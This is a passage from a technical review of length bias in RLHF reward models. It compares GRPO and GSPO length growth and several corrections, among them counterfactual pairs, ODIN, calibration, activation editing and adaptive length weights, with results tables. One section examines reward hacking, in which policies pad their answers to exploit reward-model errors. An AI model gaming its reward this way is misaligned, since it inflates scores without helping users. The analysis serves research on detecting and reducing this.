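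*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that training pushes answers to be shorter when the policy's accuracy is high and longer when it is low. In GRPO, the two effects roughly balance within each step, so the net effect on length is modest. It is stronger in GSPO, a later algorithm that weights and clips whole answers instead of single tokens. Weng and colleagues used GSPO, so the algorithm may account for part of their 10% growth in length.

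With a learned reward, length bias in the reward and dividing each answer's loss by its length should lengthen different answers. A reward that favours length gives the longer answers in a group higher scores, so growth should appear in the highest-scoring answers. Dividing the loss by length should mainly lengthen answers that score below average. A developer could separate the two causes by training four policies, one for each combination of reward (biased or length-neutral) and loss (with or without the division by length).

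Existing experiments provide only parts of this comparison. The outputs of Singhal and colleagues' harmlessness policy didn't get longer under PPO, which suggests that the reward was the main cause of growth in their other runs. Li and colleagues' published GRPO formula doesn't divide by length, so if their code matches it, loss averaging can't explain the doubling in length. Plesner and colleagues used a single GRPO setup, so the growth they saw could come from the rubric, the algorithm or both.

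### When added length is reward hacking

Added length is reward hacking when it raises the reward by exploiting an error in the reward model and doesn't improve the answer. A length curve alone isn't enough to establish either condition.

The clearest case is Singhal and colleagues' policy for open-ended questions. Standard PPO wrote 230 tokens and reached an average reward of 0.25, while the version with scaled rewards wrote 128 tokens and reached −0.05. Despite this substantial difference in reward, the judges chose between the two policies almost evenly, even though such judges often favour longer answers. Most of the hundred or so extra tokens seem to have raised the reward without improving the answers. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern of longer outputs without more helpful information.

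A summary that gets longer because it now includes the main point of the post isn't reward hacking. The reward rises because of a change that readers also value, and the labelers who edited summaries for Stiennon and colleagues made the same kind of change. Growth caused by how the loss is averaged isn't reward hacking either, because it wastes tokens without increasing the policy's reward.

Li and colleagues' results fall between these cases. Since a policy with shorter answers did equally well on the same benchmarks, the doubling in length was unnecessary. But the two policies' answers may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the extra length was padding.

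To test whether the 4,900-token answers are padded, editors could condense each one to about 2,000 tokens, keeping every point that bears on the question, and lawyers or financial analysts could compare the two versions without the rubric. If the experts preferred the condensed version or had no preference, the extra length was mostly padding. If the editors could not reach 2,000 tokens without cutting points that the experts wanted, the policy had learned to elaborate. The comparison should include answers that ended before the token limit, because experts would mark down an answer that stops mid-sentence, whatever its length.

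## Can length be removed from the reward without losing accuracy?

Length can mostly be removed from the reward without losing accuracy. Several corrections make scores correlate much less with length and change overall accuracy by at most a few points. Policies trained with a corrected reward usually write shorter answers and do better in comparisons that control for length. The main exception is balancing the training pairs by length, which lowered accuracy by seven to nine points on three datasets. Even a loss that large isn't necessarily harmful, because the test labels can contain the same preference for length that the correction removes.

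### Why a successful correction can lower accuracy

Suppose a test has 100 pairs of answers. In 60 pairs, one answer is clearly better and annotators choose it; the better answer is longer in half of these pairs. In the other 40, the two answers are equally good, and annotators choose the longer one 28 times. A reward model that prefers the better answer, and the longer one when quality is equal, will match 88 of the labels. Without its preference for length, it will still match the 60 clear cases but only about half of the other 40, for a total of about 80. Its accuracy falls by about eight points even though it judges quality as well as before.

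Comparing accuracy on the two halves of the test helps distinguish this kind of loss from real damage to the model. In the example, accuracy falls from 100% to 76% on pairs where the longer response is preferred, but rises from 71% to 86% on pairs where the shorter one is. A correction that made the model worse at identifying the better response would tend to lower both.

If length and the model's other cues are independent, removing length shouldn't lower accuracy by much more than the always-longer rule's lead over guessing. In this example, the rule scores 58%, eight points better than guessing, and the model also lost eight points.

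Removing length from the reward can also raise accuracy. Many reward models rely on length more than annotators do and pick a worse answer because it is longer. Correcting for length fixes some of these errors, even when the answers labeled better tend to be longer.

### Changing the training pairs

Singhal and colleagues tried three changes to the preference data. First, they balanced it by grouping pairs by difference in length, in steps of ten tokens, and dropping pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference. Second, they augmented it with random pairs, in which the rejected answer to a prompt counts as better than the chosen answer to some other prompt. These pairs train the model to prefer answers that address the question. They may also weaken the preference for length, since the winners come from the rejected answers, which are shorter on average. Third,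 they trained only on the roughly half of the pairs that an earlier reward model had been least confident about.

Each cell gives accuracy and the within-prompt correlation with length.

| Training pairs | Open-ended questions | StackExchange | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
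| Random pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

Adding random pairs lowered the correlation between length and reward on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. Balancing nearly eliminated the correlation on two of them, but it lowered accuracy on all three, by 8.9, 8.1 and 6.9 points.

On open-ended questions, always choosing the longer answer is only 5.7 points more accurate than guessing, so losing length as a cue probably doesn't account for the full 8.9-point drop. Balancing also discards at least 11% of the pairs here, and a model with 52.6% accuracy has learned almost nothing. On StackExchange, choosing the longer answer is 9.6 points better than guessing, so losing that cue could explain the whole drop.

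The trained policies support that reading. This table gives each policy's average response length in tokens after PPO and its win rate against the policy trained with the original reward model.

| Training pairs | Open-ended questions | StackExchange | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Balanced by length | not reported | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Random pairs added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
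| Low-confidence pairs only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

On StackExchange, the balanced reward model was eight points less accurate but produced a better policy with much shorter answers. Random pairs shortened answers to open-ended questions by 40% with no measurable loss. In conversation, they made answers longer and worse despite lowering the reward model's correlation with length, so a weaker correlation evidently doesn't guarantee shorter answers.

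Balancing can only drop pairs that already exist, and in those pairs length and content vary together. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, wrote new pairs in which only one of the two changes. Suppose a reward model scores a 300-word answer A above an 80-word answer B. The method has two steps:

- GPT-4o-mini rewrites A to about B's length with the same meaning. If the model now prefers B, its original choice probably depended on length, and B over the shortened A becomes a training pair.
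- GPT-4o-mini also writes a version of A with the same length but worse content, for example with details removed or facts replaced. A over this version becomes a second training pair.

The researchers started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and produced about 945,000 rewritten pairs from them. For 47% of the original pairs, more than half of the rewrites reversed a reference reward model's choice. The researchers combined the rewrites that reversed its choice with the matching same-length pairs to form a training set of about 412,000 pairs.

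The labels from the first step are weak evidence that B is better, because they rely on the same reward model ratings that the method is meant to correct. If annotators preferred A for something that the shortening removed, the new label is wrong.

Kim and colleagues compared their model with the reward model it started from and with ODIN, a correction to the training objective. They rebuilt ODIN on the same 3-billion-parameter base. The third column gives results on Chatbot Arena pairs in which the user chose the much shorter answer. The last three columns describe the policies trained with PPO, judged against Llama-2-7B-chat.

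| Reward model | RewardBench | Shorter answer preferred | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.6 | 24.9 | 19.0 | 28.5 | 2,048 |
| ODIN | 49.6 | 46.3 | 12.2 | 11.3 | 1,026 |
| Counterfactual pairs | 50.6 | 49.3 | 37.2 | 32.6 | 1,118 |

The paper concludes that the method reduces length bias without harming general performance. But the original model's overall accuracy on RewardBench was already about 50%, which is what guessing would score. That average combined 72% on chat with 33% on safety, and both moved to about 50% after the correction. The 49.3% on pairs where the shorter response is preferred is also about what guessing would score.

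The policy results are harder to dismiss, because the length-controlled win rate nearly doubled while answers shrank by almost half. Shorter answers alone can't explain the gain, since ODIN's policy wrote equally short answers and did badly. Perhaps the same-length pairs trained the reward model to detect missing or altered details, which RewardBench hardly tests. Training also had to update the whole network. When Kim and colleagues updated only a small set of added weights, accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred stayed at 24.8%.

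### Changing the training objective

Another approach keeps the pairs and gives length somewhere else to go. Shen and colleagues did this in 2023 with a product of experts, which trains two scoring models together. One is the main expert, with score m, and the other is meant to capture length, with score l:

P(A beats B) = σ([m(A) − m(B)] + [l(A) − l(B)])

Multiplying the two experts' probabilities and rescaling gives exactly this sum of their leads. If the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time, as on Singhal and colleagues' open-ended questions, a length expert that gives longer answers a lead of 0.23 points accounts for the imbalance. Training then no longer pushes the main expert, on average, to favor longer answers. After training, developers discard the length expert and use m alone.

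The formula does not guarantee this split, however. A main expert that adds one point to the longer answer and a length expert that subtracts 0.77 would make the same predictions. Shen and colleagues disrupt the meaning of the length expert's input text so that length is the easiest thing for it to learn, but the main expert can still learn length.

ODIN, from 2024, addresses this directly. One network has two output layers, for quality (q) and length (l), and training adds a term based on their correlations ρ with length. Slightly simplified, the loss is

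loss = −log σ([q(chosen) − q(rejected)] + [l(chosen) − l(rejected)]) + λ · (|ρ(q, length)| − ρ(l, length))

The added term is smallest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with length. Policy training then uses only the quality score.

A correlation penalty can miss a curved relation. If scores rise up to 200 words and fall at the same rate beyond that, the correlation can be zero even though length still predicts the score. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, therefore penalise mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only if the two are independent. Their goal is to maximise

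I(preference; prompt and answers) − λ · I(preference; which answer is longer)

The first part amounts to the usual Bradley–Terry loss. For the second, which is too hard to compute exactly, they train a small classifier. It looks at the difference between the network's internal states for the two answers and predicts whether the chosen one is longer. The penalty for a pair is

log q(its own length label) − average of log q(length label of each pair in the batch)

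where q is the probability from the classifier. If the internal states carry no information about length, the classifier can't favour a pair's own label over the others, and the penalty is zero on average. The classifier and the reward model train in alternation. (The paper prints the penalty with the opposite sign, which would encourage dependence on length and is presumably a slip.)

Because the length label records only which answer is longer, this version does not use the method's ability to handle more complex relations. The measured effect on length was also modest, with the correlation on RM-Bench falling from 0.533 with ordinary training to 0.468. Ordinary training produced a positive correlation even though the chosen side of the training data was shorter on average than the rejected side (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt).

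Raising λ from 1 to 10 had a far larger effect:

| Penalty strength | Easy pairs | Normal pairs | Hard pairs | Favours the more elaborate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 88.9 | 73.6 | 47.9 | 71 |
| λ = 10 | 74.9 | 71.3 | 64.4 | 55 |

Accuracy on the easy and hard columns moves in opposite directions, as expected when a reward model stops relying on style. The 2.3-point loss on normal pairs, where both answers have the same style, is better evidence of real damage. Li, Cheng and colleagues also report that RewardBench accuracy drops significantly at λ = 10, and they use λ = 1 in their main experiments.

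After PPO from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the policy trained with this penalty averaged 66.2 on nine benchmarks, compared with 62.8 for the baseline and 63.1 for a product of experts. About three quarters of the gain over the baseline comes from one trivia test, on which the policies' scores ranged from 31 to 56, so the average is sensitive to that test. The AlpacaEval results are clearer, with a length-controlled win rate of 19.7%, against 13.2% with a public Skywork reward model and 11.4% with the product of experts. Answers to Arena-Hard prompts averaged 679 tokens, down from 754 for the baseline. Training the reward model took 67 minutes instead of 50.

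Wang and others proposed a causal method in 2025 that penalises differences between whole distributions, measured by the maximum mean discrepancy. Li, Cheng and colleagues object that such a strict constraint can push together the scores of answers that really differ. They didn't test the method because its code wasn't public.

### Subtracting a fitted curve

Developers often download a reward model that someone else trained, and then they can only correct its scores. The simplest way is a length penalty:

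corrected score = r(x, y) − 0.001 · (number of characters)

The fixed rate is a problem because reward models score on different scales. Huang and colleagues found that a rate that suits one model can have almost no effect on another, such as Eurus-RM-7b. A fixed rate also worsens the bias of a model that already prefers short answers.

Their own method, post-hoc calibration, estimates the effect of length from the scores themselves. It starts with a large set of scored answers and no preference labels. For any given length, it takes the answers closest to that length, gives the nearest ones the most weight and fits a straight line through their scores. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. Joined together, these local fits give a curve f, and

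corrected score = r(x, y) − f(length of y)

Suppose the curve for some reward model passes through 1.0 at 100 words, 1.8 at 200 and 2.4 at 400. Here are three invented answers to one prompt:

| Answer | Words | Original score | Fitted length term | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| B | 200 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| C | 400 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

The correction changes the order from C, B, A to B, A, C, so best-of-three selection returns B instead of C. The probability that C beats A falls from 77% to 45%.

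Whether A should rank above C depends on why the curve rises. If half of the rise reflects real quality, only the other half is bias. Measured from A's length, B should then lose 0.4 points and C 0.7, which leaves A at 1.7, B at 2.3 and C at 2.2. B still scores highest, but C now beats A. Huang and colleagues show that a constant in front of the fitted term smoothly adjusts the strength of the correction, but a developer can't determine the right constant from the scores alone.

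Across 33 reward models on RewardBench, calibration reduced the average size of the rank correlation with length from 0.293 to 0.023. The length penalty reduced it only to 0.209, partly because it made some models prefer short answers. Accuracy went up for most models. The best variant, which applies a length penalty before calibrating, raised accuracy by 3.1 points on average, and the largest loss for any model was about one point. Calibration takes about 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 answers.

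When Huang and colleagues chose DPO training pairs using calibrated scores instead of the original ones, the length-controlled win rate rose by about 9.5 points for a Llama policy and about 7 for a Gemma one. They also used reward models to rank 184 language models. Calibration brought these rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's, which are based on human votes, even though Arena voters tend to favour longer answers. The uncorrected reward models had apparently given length more weight than people do.

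The lower correlations with length are pooled ones, though, and calibration need not reduce the within-prompt ones.

### Fitting the curve during training

Zhao and colleagues combine a fitted curve with further training. They begin with an ordinary reward model and the small network described earlier, whose output f(length) tracks the scores as closely as length alone allows. The two then take turns, eight steps at a time. On its turns, the reward model minimises

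loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) + |ρ(r, f(length))|

Each time the reward model's scores stop following the current curve, the small network fits a new one. Unlike calibration, this method changes the reward model itself, so the reward model can learn other cues to replace length.

The table compares four reward models trained on the same human-labelled pairs from Anthropic. The longer answer was preferred in 58% of the test pairs. The last column averages each model's accuracy on the pairs where the longer answer was preferred and its accuracy on the pairs where the shorter one was. This gives the accuracy on a test where longer and shorter answers win equally often.

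| Base model and method | All pairs | Longer-preferred | Shorter-preferred | Average of the halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, standard | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen, length penalty | 70.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 | 69.4 |
| Qwen, ODIN | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 | 69.1 |
| Qwen, bias fitting | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, standard | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 | 64.2 |
| Gemma, length penalty | 67.3 | 79.4 | 51.8 | 65.6 |
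| Gemma, ODIN | 67.8 | 76.8 | 56.7 | 66.8 |
| Gemma, bias fitting | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 | 67.7 |

Bias fitting lowers the Qwen model's overall accuracy by 0.4 points but raises its average of the halves by 0.9. For the Gemma model, overall accuracy rises by 0.9 points and the average of the halves by 3.5. Accuracy on longer-preferred pairs falls by 7 to 12 points. That drop does not by itself show serious damage because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, ranking answers purely by length would score 100% on those pairs.

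The accuracies also imply how often each model scores the longer answer higher. The correction lowers this share from about 65% of pairs to 57% for Qwen, and from 69% to 54% for Gemma. The annotators chose the longer answer in 58% of pairs, so both corrected models favor longer answers roughly as often as people do.

They then used each reward model for best-of-8 selection and to relabel 8,000 pairs for DPO. The table gives the length-controlled win rate against the starting model, with average length in tokens in parentheses.

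| Reward model | Best-of-8, Qwen | Best-of-8, Gemma | DPO, Qwen | DPO, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.3% (148) | 62.9% (179) | 58.6% (254) | 57.4% (267) |
| Length penalty | 69.2% (144) | 62.7% (158) | 57.7% (227) | 57.8% (250) |
| ODIN | 71.4% (115) | 63.5% (168) | 58.9% (244) | 58.0% (214) |
| Bias fitting | 72.6% (125) | 66.7% (123) | 62.2% (174) | 59.5% (189) |

Bias fitting has the highest win rate in all four columns, one to three points above the next method. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about three points, so no single lead is convincing, but leads in all four columns are harder to attribute to chance. Zhao and colleagues themselves question whether the correlation between reward and length should be zero, since people often want the more detailed answer.

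### Editing the activations

Fein and colleagues correct a finished model from the inside. A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers h, its final activations, and computes the score from them. They average h over padded correct solutions to mathematics problems, subtract the average over concise correct solutions, and scale the difference to length one. The result is a direction p that separates padded text from concise text. They then remove whatever part of an answer's activations lies along it:

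h′ = h − (p · h) p

Since the last layer is linear, with weights w, this has a simple effect on the score:

corrected score = r(x, y) − (w · p)(p · h)

An answer's score therefore changes in proportion to how strongly the network represents it as padded. The sign of w · p shows whether the model rewarded or penalised padding along this direction, so the same procedure corrects either bias.

In the next table, the padding columns give the change in accuracy when the correct solution is padded, in points. Zero would be ideal.

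| Reward model | Padding, before | Padding, after | RewardBench 2, before | RewardBench 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | 26.4 | 24.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 89.4 | 89.5 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 69.8 | 69.0 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| AllenAI Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 79.8 | 77.9 |

In an extreme case of harmless loss, the DeBERTa model's accuracy on padded correct solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%. The 37 points it lost had come from length rather than mathematical ability. The AllenAI model's 1.9-point drop on RewardBench 2 may be a real loss. Fein and colleagues call the corrected models no worse than the originals, but their test is lenient, allowing a loss of up to five points.

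The correction works less well for Skywork-V2-Llama, where most of the penalty on padding remains. A single direction may not capture everything this model has learned about length.

Fein and colleagues built a new direction for general requests from 293 prompts like those in AlpacaEval and tested it on 512 others, with 64 answers to each. The average size of the within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The length-controlled win rate after best-of-n selection rose for four of the five reward models. In mathematics, the correct answer ranked first slightly more often, 62.8% of the time instead of 62.1%. These small gains are unsurprising because the newer models' within-prompt correlations were already weak.

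Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, measure how each neuron's activation correlates with five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and overlap with the prompt. For each feature, they select the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations. They fix these neurons at their median values whenever the model scores an answer, so the neurons' activations are the same for long and short answers. They fix fewer than 2% of the neurons, mostly in the early layers. Choosing how many to fix for each feature requires labelled pairs, and they used 500 from RewardBench.

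### Which methods researchers have compared on equal terms

Shinoda and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of corrections for finished models. They applied a length penalty, calibration and their own method to the same two reward models, FsfairX (based on Llama) and GRM (based on Gemma). This is what happened to the more biased of the two, FsfairX:

| Correction | RewardBench, longer-preferred | RewardBench, shorter-preferred | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard |
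|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| Length penalty | 93.5 | 85.1 | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| Calibration | 93.5 | 86.0 | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| Neuron intervention | 95.3 | 78.0 | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |

They present the neuron intervention as avoiding trade-offs, because the other two methods lower accuracy on longer-preferred and easy pairs. But a working correction should lower accuracy on those pairs to some extent. The neuron intervention avoids this loss mainly by changing very little, and the 17-point gap between the two halves of RewardBench remains. Calibration overcorrects FsfairX on RM-Bench, where the model picks the more elaborate answer in only 40% of easy and hard pairs, down from 69%. With GRM, the same method brings the rate almost exactly to 50%.

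They also used each corrected reward model to choose DPO training pairs for a Llama and a Gemma policy. The averages over the four combinations, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, are

| Correction | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 53.3 | 2,068 |
| Length penalty | 52.8 | 47.9 | 1,616 |
| Calibration | 50.9 | 50.4 | 1,807 |
| Neuron intervention | 49.6 | 54.6 | 2,052 |

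The plain length penalty has the highest length-controlled win rate in all four combinations and the lowest ordinary win rate in three. The two measures rank the corrections in opposite orders. The ordinary win rate probably gives too much credit for length, and the length-controlled one may remove credit for useful detail, so the choice of correction depends on which error is worse. Calibration raised the length-controlled win rate by one to five points in these runs, less than in Huang and colleagues' runs.

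Other direct comparisons cover only a few methods each. Zhao and colleagues tested bias fitting, ODIN and a length penalty on the same data and base models. Li, Cheng and colleagues compared their penalty with a length penalty, a product of experts and a method that adapts to the request. Fein and colleagues found that removing a direction reduced the within-prompt correlation more than calibration did, and gave better length-controlled win rates. Kim and colleagues gave ODIN the same base model as their own method, but only their method had the extra rewritten pairs, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data.

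ODIN's results depended heavily on the setting. It slightly improved on the standard reward model in all four of Zhao and colleagues' policy tests, but in Kim and colleagues' test it produced a worse policy than the uncorrected model. ODIN was the competing method in both studies.

All three studies report clear gains in length-controlled win rates, but none directly compares counterfactual pairs, the mutual-information penalty and bias fitting. The studies also rely on language models to judge the trained policies. Until people compare the answers, it will remain unclear how much of the text these corrections remove was padding.

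## Can a reward model learn how long each answer should be?

A reward model can learn to check whether an answer keeps to a length stated in the request. There is much less evidence that it can infer a suitable length when the request doesn't state one. The main method that attempts this is more accurate than methods that remove length altogether, but its tests don't show that it has learned which requests call for longer answers.

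A reward model could predict annotators' choices more accurately if it learned which requests call for longer answers. Suppose annotators choose the longer answer 80% of the time on half of all requests and 40% of the time on the other half. A model that always picks the longer answer matches their choice 60% of the time, and one that guesses at random matches it 50% of the time. A model that can tell the two kinds of request apart, and picks the longer answer on the first kind and the shorter on the second, matches it 70% of the time.

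### A weight for length that depends on the prompt

ArmoRM, one of the reward models in the RMB comparison, was an early step in this direction. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained it to predict 19 ratings of an answer, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network then uses the prompt to decide how much each rating counts. Before this weighting, the model subtracts a fixed multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the other ratings, so that none of them correlates with verbosity on a reference dataset. This correction is the same for every prompt, so although the network can give safety more weight when a request is dangerous, it can't restore the effect of verbosity when a reader wants detail.

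Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, made the weight of length itself depend on the prompt. Their reward model has three output layers, or heads, on top of one language model. The first gives a quality score q and the second a length score l. The third sees only the prompt and gives a weight w:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x) · l(x, y)

Suppose the shorter of two answers scores 0.3 points higher on quality, and the longer one scores 1 point higher on length. The longer answer wins by 0.2 points if the length score has a weight of 0.5, but the shorter one wins by the same margin if the weight is 0.1.

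The heads train together on the usual Bradley–Terry loss. An added term separates the quality score from length, as in ODIN. Further terms train the quality and length heads to each predict the annotators' choices on their own, and discourage overlap between the two heads' weights. Unlike ODIN, this method keeps the length head after training. The third head is given no target weight for each prompt. It learns only from which answer won, since a higher weight lowers the loss when the longer answer won and raises it when the shorter one did.

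### What the adaptive model gains

The main test used WebGPT, a collection of about 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-domain questions. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors on shorter-preferred pairs | Errors on longer-preferred pairs | Scores the longer answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2 | 64.2 | 19.5 | 74 |
| Trained on balanced pairs | 59.1 | 37.2 | 44.3 | 48 |
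| ODIN | 57.9 | 39.1 | 45.1 | 48 |
| Adaptive | 63.2 | 46.6 | 30.5 | 60 |

The last column requires the share of longer-preferred pairs, which follows from the first row. The standard model is right on 80.5% of the longer-preferred pairs and 35.8% of the others. If s is the share of longer-preferred pairs, then

0.805 · s + 0.358 · (1 − s) = 0.622

which gives s = 0.59. The other rows fit this share to within about half a point.

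Removing length lowers overall accuracy because the longer answer is preferred in 59% of pairs. Compared with the standard model, ODIN's accuracy is 25 points higher on pairs where the shorter answer is preferred and 26 points lower on pairs where the longer one is. Weighted by the share of each kind of pair, ODIN gains about 10 points of overall accuracy (0.41 × 25) and loses about 15 (0.59 × 26). This makes it slightly less accurate than always choosing the longer answer, which would score 59% here.

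ODIN's drop in accuracy is a poor measure of how well it judges quality. On a test where longer and shorter answers won equally often, the standard model would score 58.2% and ODIN 57.9%, so almost all of the drop came from no longer relying on length. The adaptive model would score 61.5%, about three points above the standard model, which is better evidence for the method than its one-point gain on the original pairs.

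The adaptive model also scores the longer answer higher about as often as annotators prefer the longer answer. Yet Bu and colleagues report a correlation of only −0.02 between its scores and answer length, down from 0.51 for the standard model. Both results can hold if the correlation was calculated over answers to different prompts pooled together.

Results with other base models and other data are less favourable:

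| Test | Standard | Balanced pairs | ODIN | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, Vicuna-13B | 63.3 | 57.6 | 58.7 | 62.9 |
| WebGPT, Llama-3-8B | 64.5 | 61.0 | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| Anthropic conversations, Vicuna-7B | 63.4 | 63.3 | 63.1 | 65.1 |
| StackExchange, Vicuna-7B | 60.7 | 54.2 | 54.4 | 59.1 |

Including the first test, the adaptive model beats both other corrections in all five settings but beats the standard model in only two.

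Bu and colleagues then trained policies with PPO and used GPT-4o to compare each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the standard reward model.

| Policy | Average length (tokens) | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 198 | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Balanced pairs | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| Adaptive | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

The standard policy's answers averaged 261 tokens, so the adaptive policy did at least as well with somewhat shorter ones. But the comparison seems to have used only 100 questions. Bu and colleagues also give these rates for two halves of the questions, and every figure is a multiple of 2%, as it would be with 50 questions in each half. With so few questions, 37 wins against 28 losses could easily be chance.

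Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, tried the adaptive method on process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. The reward model picked one of 16 solutions to each mathematics problem. With the method, average accuracy fell on solutions from each of three language models, from 57.9% to 57.6%, from 48.2% to 43.8% and from 44.8% to 40.9%, and the chosen solutions were 9% to 20% longer. Zheng and colleagues were promoting a competing correction, and Bu and colleagues designed the adaptive method for a very different task from scoring steps in mathematics. Still, the result gives no reason to expect the method to work in new settings without adjustment.

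### Does the model recognise requests that need a long answer?

Bu and colleagues divide questions into "length-sensitive" ones, where people want detail, and "length-neutral" ones, such as what gives garlic its spice, where they want a direct answer. In the experiments, however, they classified a question as length-sensitive if the longer answer had won and as length-neutral if the shorter one had.

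This split depends on whether the annotator picked the longer or the shorter answer, not on a property of the request. Even if annotators ignored length, about half of the questions would count as length-sensitive. The two error rates in the first table are therefore the error rates on longer-preferred and shorter-preferred pairs, and they can't show that the third head gives high weights to the right questions.

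A fixed weight might have produced similar results. The adaptive model's error rates lie between those of the standard model and ODIN on both halves, but removing only part of the effect of length on every question could also produce that pattern. Replacing w(x) with its average over all prompts and measuring accuracy again would test this, but Bu and colleagues don't report this comparison.

They did run one test that doesn't depend on which answer won. They took comparisons from four Reddit forums, on academic life, cooking, baking and legal advice, and changed the lengths of the answers in both directions:

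length effect = |accuracy with the chosen answer lengthened and the rejected one shortened − accuracy with the reverse|

A model that ignores length would have a length effect of zero. For each forum, the researchers compared the length effect with the correlation between people's ratings and length. The standard model's length effect was high in all four forums, and ODIN's was lower. The adaptive model's length effect followed the human correlation more closely from forum to forum.

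This is the best evidence that the weight on length adapts to the request, but it covers only four forums. Two unrelated rankings of four items have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly, and a rough match is much more likely. The length effect is also unsigned, so a model that favoured short answers in one forum would look the same as one that favoured long answers. Because an accuracy gap and a correlation are on different scales, the test can't show whether the model gave length the right weight in any forum.

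### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Another approach avoids predicting a suitable length. *Think When You Need* (2025) adjusts the reward during training by comparing a group of N answers to the same prompt:

reward = s − (c / N) · d

Here, s is the reward model's score, c is the number of shorter answers that score at least as well, and d is the gap to the next lower score. Suppose three answers of 300, 150 and 100 words score 2.0, 2.0 and 1.5. The 300-word answer loses 0.17 points (1/3 × 0.5) because a shorter answer scored equally well. The other two lose nothing.

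Because c is always less than N, the deduction is smaller than the gap to the next lower score, so an answer never drops below one that the reward model scored worse. This limits how well the method corrects length bias, since a long answer keeps its place even if it scored higher because of its length. If the reward model had given the 300-word answer 2.1 points just for being longer, no shorter answer would have matched its score and the deduction would have been zero.

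### Stating the length in the request

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many requests don't determine a suitable length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the user is on a phone or preparing a document. The paper proposes putting a length limit in the prompt and training the policy to keep to it.

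Strong models of the time often failed to follow word limits. One test added a limit to each AlpacaEval prompt, equal to the length of the shortest answer from three leading models. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49% of prompts and Claude 3 Opus on 37%.

The LIFT training method turns ordinary preference pairs into pairs with length limits. If the longer answer won, one new pair has a limit that both answers meet, and the label stays the same. A second has a limit between the two lengths, so the longer answer breaks it and becomes the loser. If the shorter answer won, the label stays the same in both new pairs. LIFT produced 5,954 new pairs from 3,200 human-labelled ones. By this rule, about a third of the new pairs reverse the annotators' choice.

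Adding these pairs to the original ones when training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with DPO cut the share of its answers over the length limit from 65.8% to 7.1%. Its win rate against a baseline that always met the limit rose from 4.6% to 13.6%, but every answer over the limit counted as a loss. Among answers within the limit, the win rate was about 13% with ordinary DPO and 15% with LIFT, so nearly all of the gain came from obeying the limit.

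### The response-conditioned model

Training a reward model on such pairs works less well. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, using an extended version of LIFT that also includes minimum lengths. The resulting reward models learned to check length limits, recognising which answer met the limit in 85% to 95% of pairs. But they judged quality only about as well as standard models, scoring 50% to 63% on a test in which length was no help.

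Cai and colleagues also found that standard reward models barely used the prompt. When they replaced each prompt in a test set with an unrelated one, accuracy stayed between 56% and 64%, and the models preferred the same response as before in 85% to 90% of pairs. A model that uses the prompt so little has little information about how long the answer should be.

Their solution reverses the usual comparison. Ordinary training compares two answers to one prompt, while the response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model compares two prompts for one answer. Each original pair supplies two new comparisons:

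- The chosen answer should score higher with its original prompt than with the same prompt plus a length limit that the answer breaks.
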